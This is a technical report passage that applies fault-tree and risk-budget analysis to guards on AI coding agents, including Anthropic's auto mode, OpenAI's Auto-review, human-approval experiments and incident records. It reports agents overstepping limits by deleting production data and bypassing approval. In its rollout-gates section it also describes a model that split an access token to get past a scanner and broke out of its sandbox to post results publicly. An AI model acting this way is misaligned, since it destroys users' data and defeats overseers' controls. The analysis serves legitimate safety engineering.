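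For the coding agent, the sequence starts when the agent proposes a destructive call. A rule layer can earn credit if the agent cannot edit the rules and tests show that the layer catches at least 90% of such calls. Yang's rule layer, with a miss rate of 13.4%, would fall just short of that threshold, and it would fall far short on unfamiliar cases. A judge that runs on the same model as the agent is a doubtful candidate for credit, because the misunderstanding that led the agent to propose the call may also lead the judge to approve it.

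A second judge gets no credit if the first already has it. This rule understates the second judge's benefit, since Opus caught about half of what Haiku missed. But LOPA is meant to be cautious, and the rule prevents an analyst from claiming a hundredfold reduction when the two judges together achieve only a twentyfold reduction.

Protected and tested backups are easier to justify, since they work in a different way from the guard.

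### A person as a layer

Many operators regard human approval as the final protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of it with 1,053 paid software testers. The testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command had no harmful effect. Anthropic's classifier, a judge in this report's terminology, also classified the same commands.

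| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Both missed 110 commands, only slightly more than the 100 or so expected if they had missed commands independently. The main problem is that people missed so many. Together, a person and the classifier missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone and 86.4% for people alone.

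Multiplication-equivalent layers can overstate how much a second layer adds, because the measure rises when the layers' miss rates are very unequal. The person and the classifier come to a nearly perfect 1.92 layers, but the value would be 1.88 even if the person had caught nothing that the classifier missed. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside each result. For Haiku and Opus, it is 1.00.

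People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. A guard that refers many harmless calls to a person can therefore make that person less attentive to the dangerous ones. The human layer's performance then depends on that guard's false alarm rate, even if the two check for different things.

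The experiment is an imperfect measure of how well people review requests at work. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was making the classifier the default in its product. The testers were not protecting their own files and may have cared less than an employee would. They also saw a stream of ordinary requests. Someone who receives two referrals a day, each with the judge's reason for concern, might do much better, but the study did not test this.

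A referral should not count as a catch until the operator has measured how often reviewers stop the referred actions. If people reviewed GPT-5.5's 47 referrals as these testers did, they would stop about six of the actions, and the model's miss rate would be 8.7% instead of 1.4%. Under LOPA, approval of this quality would earn no credit.

### The worked tree with two judges

Suppose that the company with the coding agent replaces its rule layer with a second judge, and that each judge still misses 10% of destructive calls. The analyst now needs an event C, "both judges miss the call for a shared reason". The guard branch of the tree changes from RJ + B to

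J₁J₂ + C + B

A cut set such as {M, J₁, J₂, D} now has a shorter counterpart, {M, C, D}, because one shared weakness, C, can make both judges miss. With β at 0.46, C has a probability of 0.046, and each judge misses separately with a probability of 0.054. The guard passes 0.054² + 0.046 + 0.001, or about 5.0% of destructive calls, compared with 1.1% in the original design, so the company loses data about four and a half times as often.

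The same calculation gives the following results for other combinations, at a million actions a week and with the other assumptions unchanged:

| Guard | Destructive calls passed | Expected time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.1% | 1 week |
| Two judges | 5.0% | 2 weeks |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.1% | 9 weeks |
| Rule layer, one judge and a person | 1.05% | 9.5 weeks |
| Rule layer and two judges | 0.6% | 17 weeks |

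The row with a person assumes that someone reviews every call the guard passes and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the same share that testers caught among the dangerous commands the classifier allowed. The time between losses would increase by about three days, but the company would have to review nearly a million calls a week.

Every row with a rule layer depends on the assumption that the layer misses calls independently of the judges, which is reasonable only when there is no attacker. If attackers write their instructions so that the resulting commands match no rule, the rule layer misses all the injected calls, which make up a quarter of the destructive proposals in the example. With one judge behind the rules, the expected time between losses then falls from nine weeks to three. With two judges, it falls from 17 weeks to six, provided the attackers have not also found a wording that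 gets past both.

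## What guards and incident records show in real use

The miss rates in the worked tree are invented, and the experiments on stacked guards mostly used prepared test cases. Figures from guards in real use are scarcer, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published some. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a judge that approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI has a similar guard, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Public databases of AI incidents, by contrast, mostly contain cases in which nothing stopped the agent in time.

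### How auto mode handles a call

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, which by November was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a call goes through up to three tiers:

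1. An allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add rules of their own.
2. Edits inside the project folder run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.
3. A judge, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, rules on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

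When a session enters auto mode, the harness disables user rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as one that permits every Python command. If such a rule stayed in force, the calls that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier, which is event B (the bypass) in the fault tree. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, which might contain arguments for a bad action, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. (A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.) As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic also tested a classifier that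 received the agent's messages and the call results, and it did worse on actions the user had not authorised. Another version, which received only the tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and the second answer stands. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

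| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Misses, of 52 real overeager actions | Misses, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the worked tree, either the rule layer or the judge could block a call, so their misses sat under an AND gate. Here the harness blocks a call only if both stages flag it. A dangerous call gets through if either stage clears it, so their misses sit under an OR gate, and the second stage can only raise the miss rate. Of the calls the filter flags, the second stage clears about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the overeager ones. For an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day, this cuts wrongful blocks from 85 to four.

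After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process. A limit is necessary because each retry gives the guard another chance to miss, as does each repeated ticket from an attacker. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one try gets through is 43% for three independent tries and 84% for ten. Retries of the same action are hardly independent, so the real figures are probably lower.

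### Misjudged consent

The 17% is about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30% for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 8%, nine or more misses would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. The synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to constructed leaks.

The 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and the classifier may well do worse on those.

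All 52 are "overeager" actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it might use a credential it happened to find or delete something in its way. The worked tree puts these actions under "other", but Anthropic had enough examples from its own testing to tune the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes. An analyst drawing the tree today should therefore give overeager actions their own branch.

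In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. The user asked for a clean-up but never agreed to a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

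None of the five rows in the guard's FMEA table covers this failure. The nearest is the stale policy, but there somebody did once grant the permission. A new row might read:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How staff would notice | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged consent | A vague request or an earlier approval resembles permission | The guard approves a call that nobody authorised | The damage appears | For irreversible calls, the user confirms the exact action and target |

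Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The rule in the table avoids the problem for a few calls by no longer relying on the classifier to infer consent. By August, Anthropic had partly adopted this approach with "hard denies", actions the classifier should block even if the user has asked for them, such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier now also receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can better assess what the user could lose.

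### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's design relies more on a sandbox. Codex can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands there, normally without network access. If it needs to do something outside these limits, it requests approval from a second Codex agent. This reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, according to the guard's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look things up without changing anything. The reviewer therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but it also reads more text that an attacker might have written.

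When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, which still goes through the reviewer. Time-outs count separately from refusals, and the agent is told that a time-out does not prove the action unsafe.

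*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

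Seven refusals in 10,000 actions don't establish how often the agent proposes something dangerous. All seven could have been false alarms, and some of the 713 approvals could have been mistakes. Neither number would include harmful actions inside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues estimated the miss rate from synthetic cases rather than from this traffic, because ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. If it does equally well on real requests and all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct, then slightly less than one dangerous request in the 10,000 actions got through.

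The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic cases in which injected instructions tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to refuse, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a fault tree about lost data.

Neither company presents its guard as sufficient. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and that OpenAI's testers had misled it into wrongly approving actions. They also do not offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

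### Later tests by outside firms

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the gain seems to come from more than memorisation. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, so that figure does not replace the 17%.

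Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injected instructions, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero result is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate without the guard covers the same three models as the guarded tests, the guard had only about two attacks to stop in 2,160 attempts.

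The Codex results are more useful to an analyst. Without Auto-review or the sandbox, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded, and with both, 42 did. That is about 31% as many, whereas a recall of 99.3% might lead an operator to expect less than 1%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the attacks were different, their success depended on the agent as well as the reviewer, and Auto-review checks only the actions that need approval. Anthropic was also paying for a test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI had since released a newer version of Auto-review. Even so, an operator who had entered 0.7% in a fault tree as the guard's miss rate would have badly underestimated the risk from these attacks.

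### Approval rates and flagged sessions

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI counts that in its favour. Better evidence of inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, and that the 1,053 testers in the experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

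The 97% rate also excludes requests that were never shown on a screen. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic compared manual-approval and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

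Those percentages, however, cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 of each did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the rate would be 2.4%. The published gap could therefore appear even if both kinds of session did serious harm equally often.

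There is no evidence that this happened, and the gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested. But the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. A "manual" session could also include commands that ran unreviewed under a user's standing rule. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing serious harm, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate for either the guard or the users.

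Counts of refusals are also hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. Someone has to read a sample of the refused calls to tell whether any were dangerous.

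### Twelve failure modes from 695 incidents

Company figures cover one product at a time, whereas *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks across products. It draws on two public collections of news-based reports, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched for agent product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They checked 950 candidates against the linked sources and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people.

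Two of the researchers then described what had broken down in a random 200 of these incidents and grouped similar breakdowns together. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds before coding the rest. It also recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy). An incident can have more than one failure mode:

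| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing or has done | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
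| Boundary violation | It does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | An error spreads before anyone notices | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it does not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role over time | 56 | 13 |
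| Overextension of delegated authority | A permission outlives or outgrows its purpose | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on it too much | 54 | 5 |

Almost two thirds of the incidents (453) involved systems with low autonomy, and many involved chatbots or voice assistants, where an action guard would not have helped. The totals are so a poor guide to the risks of tool calls. They also depend on what journalists chose to report, and Wang and colleagues do not use them to infer how often each failure happens.

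The list is more useful as a check on an FMEA. For instance, a table that treats calls one at a time can easily leave out overextended authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated an environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. An operator who relies on human approval should therefore check that an agent cannot inherit its user's exemption from that approval.

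The databases are far from complete. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. The overlap formula used for the two hospital teams gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, of which about 23 are in neither group. The estimate is rough, because well-known incidents are more likely to reach both databases and the same incident may have different titles in the two. Neither list would include failures that a company handled without making them public.

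According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who was harmed. Without knowing whether there was a checkpoint, an analyst cannot tell whether a guard missed the call or never received it. The analyst also cannot fill in the backup branch of the fault tree without knowing whether the outcome could be undone.

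### Destroyed data and the cut sets

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without authorisation and called the rare deletions good-faith mistakes (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, HotNews, citing The Register). OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. He said this most commonly happened with full access switched on and both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

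In the tree, the agent picked the wrong target (W) and the call never reached a guard (B). The loss becomes permanent only with a third event. The tree includes deleted copies (D) and copies that will not restore (U), which suit a company's database, but many people have never made a copy of their home folder. Adding an event N for "nobody made a copy" gives the cut set {W, B, N}. A better judge would not have helped in these cases, because the user had turned the judge off.

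The PocketOS deletion also destroyed the backups, so its cut set includes D. Wang and colleagues add that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. The token it used had been issued for managing web domains but could also delete production data, which makes W the likely cause. The cut set is {W, B, D} if no guard checked the call, and {W, R, J, D} if two layers of a guard passed it. In either case, an operator could have found the weakness beforehand by testing what the token could do instead of trusting its stated purpose.

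An earlier deletion fits the tree less well. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent later reported that it had acted without permission, so the cause fits "other" better than a wrong target. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model weighs such an instruction against others. A guard rule that blocked every change until the founder lifted the freeze would not have depended on how the model weighed its instructions.

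### Which inputs the records supply

An operator who wants to fill in an FMEA or put numbers on a fault tree can take some of them from records like these:

| Input | Where it can come from | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| New rows and branches | Incident databases and a company's own incident log | Quiet or unnoticed failures are absent |
| Occurrence | Refused calls and alerts per 10,000 actions, after somebody has read them | False alarms raise it and misses lower it |
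| False alarm rate | The guard's verdicts on ordinary calls | Some of the calls may not be harmless |
| Miss rate | Known dangerous actions, run through the guard again | Few real cases, all of them noticed by somebody |
| Detection | The time between an action and the first sign of trouble | Only detected failures have one |

The false alarm rate is the easiest of these to measure, because harmless calls are plentiful. The miss rate is far less certain, and it strongly affects the result of the worked tree. Replacing the judge's invented 10% with Anthropic's 17%, with the other assumptions unchanged, cuts the expected time between losses from nine weeks to between five and six. Across the interval from 8% to 30%, the expected time ranges from about 11 weeks down to three. With the classifier alone and no rule layer, the company would lose data about every four days.

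Every incident that Wang and colleagues coded as "no timely intervention" gets a poor detection score if only detection before the call runs counts. People can also notice a problem and still fail to stop the agent in time. A Meta employee watched an agent built with OpenClaw delete her email but could not stop it from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer.

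Rare, severe events are even harder to measure. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a monitor to check tens of millions of its employees' coding sessions after the fact over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If no events occur in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. For 20 million sessions, that is 1.5 in 10 million. But this assumes that the monitor would have recognised every event, and nobody knows what share it would recognise if the model were trying to hide what it was doing. If the share is q, the limit becomes 3/(nq), so for a monitor that recognises one event in 100, the limit rises to 1.5 in 100,000.

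OpenAI checked for cases the monitor had missed by comparing its alerts with employees' own reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, but this may only mean that both caught the obvious cases, as can happen when two analysts' lists match.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, commits the company to disclosing some of its own findings. It was accompanied by six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can suggest new rows for an FMEA, but their number doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, because OpenAI chooses what to publish.

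An operator can measure unnoticed misses by planting dangerous calls among real ones and having the harness discard them whatever the guard's verdict, much as the researchers did with the 1,053 testers. The operator then knows how many dangerous calls there were, which is impossible to learn from a log of real traffic. Measuring a miss rate of 17% to within two percentage points would take about 1,350 planted calls, and the result would still cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to plant.

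## Setting rollout gates from a hazard analysis

An operator can measure a guard's miss rate with planted calls, but whether a rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what the agent can damage and how often it acts. A rollout gate therefore needs a limit to compare the measured rate with. Safety engineers often set such a limit by deciding how often they could tolerate the top event and then working down the fault tree.

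### A risk budget for the coding agent

Suppose the company with the coding agent would accept one permanent loss of production data in 1,000 weeks, or about 20 years. It begins with a pilot in which the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, or 10 million in 1,000 weeks, so the tolerable rate is one loss per 10 million actions. The original design's rate of 1.1 per 10 million is slightly too high.

If the company expands to a million actions a week and still wants no more than one loss in 20 years, the tolerable rate drops to one loss per billion actions. Qualifying for the pilot therefore doesn't qualify an agent for the full release, even if the agent hasn't changed.

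The tree's three main branches sit under an AND gate, so the company has to keep their product within the limit. With the branches in the order proposal, guard and backups, one way to divide it is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Under an OR gate, the shares add up instead. The guard's 1% might consist of 0.9% for calls that both layers miss and 0.1% for calls that bypass the guard.

The company can meet its risk budget by improving whichever safeguard is cheapest to improve. In the worked example, withdrawing the permission to delete backups and testing restores monthly reduced the chance of having no copy to 0.4%, so the guard could pass 2.5% of destructive calls instead of 1%. For the full release, the easiest way to get the remaining hundredfold reduction in risk may be to keep a second copy with another provider, where the agent's credentials can't reach it. A leak of customer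 data would need a separate budget, because backups don't prevent leaks.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, an operator needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

By the 3/n rule, the company would need 30 million actions without a loss to show directly that the agent loses data less than once in 10 million actions. The pilot would take 58 years to reach that number. Three months without a loss, or 130,000 actions, shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 43,000.

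At a million actions a week, the company would have the evidence in 30 weeks, but it would have to grant full access before knowing whether that was safe. If the true loss rate were 1 in a million actions, it could expect 30 losses in those 30 weeks.

Two papers from 1993 explain why this problem has no easy solution for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli considered life-critical software such as flight controls, where a common target is one failure in a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how well a clean record predicts future reliability. If an engineer starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, t hours without failure give only an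 even chance of another t hours without one. By that reasoning, 10 million clean actions would give the company only an even chance that the next 10 million will also be clean.

Testing the branches separately is far cheaper:

| Branch | Limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a destructive call | 1 in 1,000 actions | 3,000 ordinary actions |
| Guard passes the call | 1 in 100 | 300 dangerous test calls |
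| No restorable copy | 1 in 100 | 300 restore trials |

The total is 3,600 trials instead of 30 million. However, each of the three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong despite a clean test, so the chance that at least one is wrong could approach 15%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% raises the total to about 4,900 trials, which is still feasible.

A guard has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A guard that misses exactly 1% of dangerous calls will catch all 300 in the test about 5% of the time, as intended. At a 0.5% miss rate it passes 22% of the time, and at 0.1% it passes 74% of the time. An operator who finds this too harsh can test about 475 calls and allow one miss, which supports the same claim, but has to choose the plan before the test starts. If an operator tests 14 versions of a guard, each with a true miss rate of 1%, the chance that at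 least one passes is about even.

### What the cheaper test assumes

The saving comes from multiplying the branches together, and the multiplication can go wrong in two ways.

The branches may depend on one another. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds without assuming independence. The company can therefore safely multiply the failure rates of the guard and the backups if it tests the guard on the kind of destructive calls its agent proposes, and tests the backups after deletions made with the agent's own credential. It cannot safely do the same with the layers inside the guard, so the 300 dangerous calls have to go through the whole guard. Testing a rule layer and a judge separately would take only about 60 calls, 30 to show that each misses less than 10%. But the experiments on stacked guards found that two judges that each miss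 10% may jointly miss about 5%, rather than the 1% that multiplying gives.

The test calls may also be unrepresentative, which is harder to fix. An agent that proposes one destructive call in 10,000 actions would take three million actions to produce 300, so the operator will have to construct most of the test calls. Suppose a guard misses 0.1% of familiar dangerous calls and half of unfamiliar ones. It will pass a test of 300 familiar calls about three times in four. But if one real dangerous call in 20 is unfamiliar, the guard's true miss rate is 2.6%, well over the limit. Testing more familiar calls would make the operator more confident in an estimate that is too low.

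Restore trials have a similar weakness, since restoring one good backup 300 times is hardly more informative than restoring it once. A fixed sample also can't represent an attacker who studies the guard, so restricting what the agent can reach is the better gate for injected instructions.

Testing calls one at a time can miss failures that arise from a sequence of calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. In another case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in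 its sandbox so that it could post them publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. A test set of 300 separate calls would probably include neither behaviour.

### An autonomy ladder for network operations

A risk budget sets how strict a gate should be, but an operator also has to decide in what order to hand out powers. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a ladder of four rungs for agents that run computer networks and cloud services:

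| Rung | What the agent may do | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Links to sources, removal of sensitive data, rate limits |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries and report likely causes | Evidence from tools for each conclusion, rules for stopping and for calling a person |
| Planner–executor | Draft changes and carry out a few approved kinds | Policy checks, approval, staged rollout, a tested way back |
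| Closed loop | Make changes continuously within narrow limits | Automatic rollback, constant monitoring, regular audits |

On the third rung, checks outside the model must confirm that a change keeps the network's invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as two networks staying separate. The change then goes to a small part of the system before the rest. Each rung also has budgets for tool calls, time and risk. The risk budget is a limit ε on the probability that a proposed change breaks a policy or an invariant.

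The ladder doesn't specify a value for ε, and Bilal and colleagues write that each deployment has to calibrate its own, using an independent check for violations. A fault tree is one way to derive that value. The coding agent's budget allows a destructive call to get past the guard once in 100,000 actions (1/1,000 × 1/100), and the backups have to provide the remaining protection.

Which fault trees apply also depends on the agent's rung on the ladder. With only read access, the coding agent cannot cause the data-loss top event, but it can still leak what it reads. The company can therefore test for leaks while the agent is on the lower rungs and postpone deletion tests until just before it gets write access.

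There is little evidence for the upper rungs of the ladder. Bilal and colleagues found 13 operational systems with published evaluations: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner–executors. Four of the five planner–executors had carried out changes, mostly in test environments, but no evaluation covered the whole sequence from proposal through independent check and execution to rollback. No system showed independently assured closed-loop control. Systems inside companies may be further along, since many are never described publicly. The ladder's designers clearly present it as a proposal, and no one has yet shown that operators who follow it have fewer accidents.

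### How Anthropic widened auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode, its judge for Claude Code, in publicly documented stages. In March 2026 it was a research preview for Team plan customers. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, contained no test figures. It warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate on overeager actions separately.

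On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another mode. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and on the cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. This step came with much more evidence: the experiment with 1,053 testers, two outside attack tests, and the comparison of flagged sessions. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans. In its notice, Anthropic gave no new figures and pointed out that the August data were specific to Claude Code. Other apps have different tools, so by fault tree reasoning the October step needed its own tests. Anthropic may have run them without publishing the results.

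In one test from the August evidence, no injected instruction succeeded against auto mode in 720 attempts on each model. If those attempts were independent, the success rate is below about 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If tries at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the sample size is effectively 72, and the limit rises to about 4%.

Anthropic also used a relative criterion instead of a risk budget. Auto mode had to be "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This comparison is sensible when the alternative is manual approval, but the standard is low. The testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, so a classifier that missed 80% would have passed, although the real one missed 11%. The comparison can justify replacing manual approval, but it can't establish that an agent should have a production credential in the first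 place.

It also leaves out exposure, meaning how many actions the agents take. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If their agents take 25% more actions as a result, the accident rate per action has to fall by a fifth to keep the number of accidents the same.

OpenAI's account of its own guard, Auto-review, has a similar gap. Trębacz and colleagues write that the guard's test results gave the company enough confidence to use it internally, but they do not say what score would have stopped the company from doing so.

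### Gates between research, staff use and release

OpenAI has published more about the gates for its models as a whole. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move between stages, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

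During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. The risk rises sharply when staff start using the model, since it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model evades restrictions, and it replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. Staff who use Codex generally have to keep Auto-review on. Before public release, the company runs more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

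A rollout gate must also be able to stop work that is already under way. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

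The limits at these gates mostly concern a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

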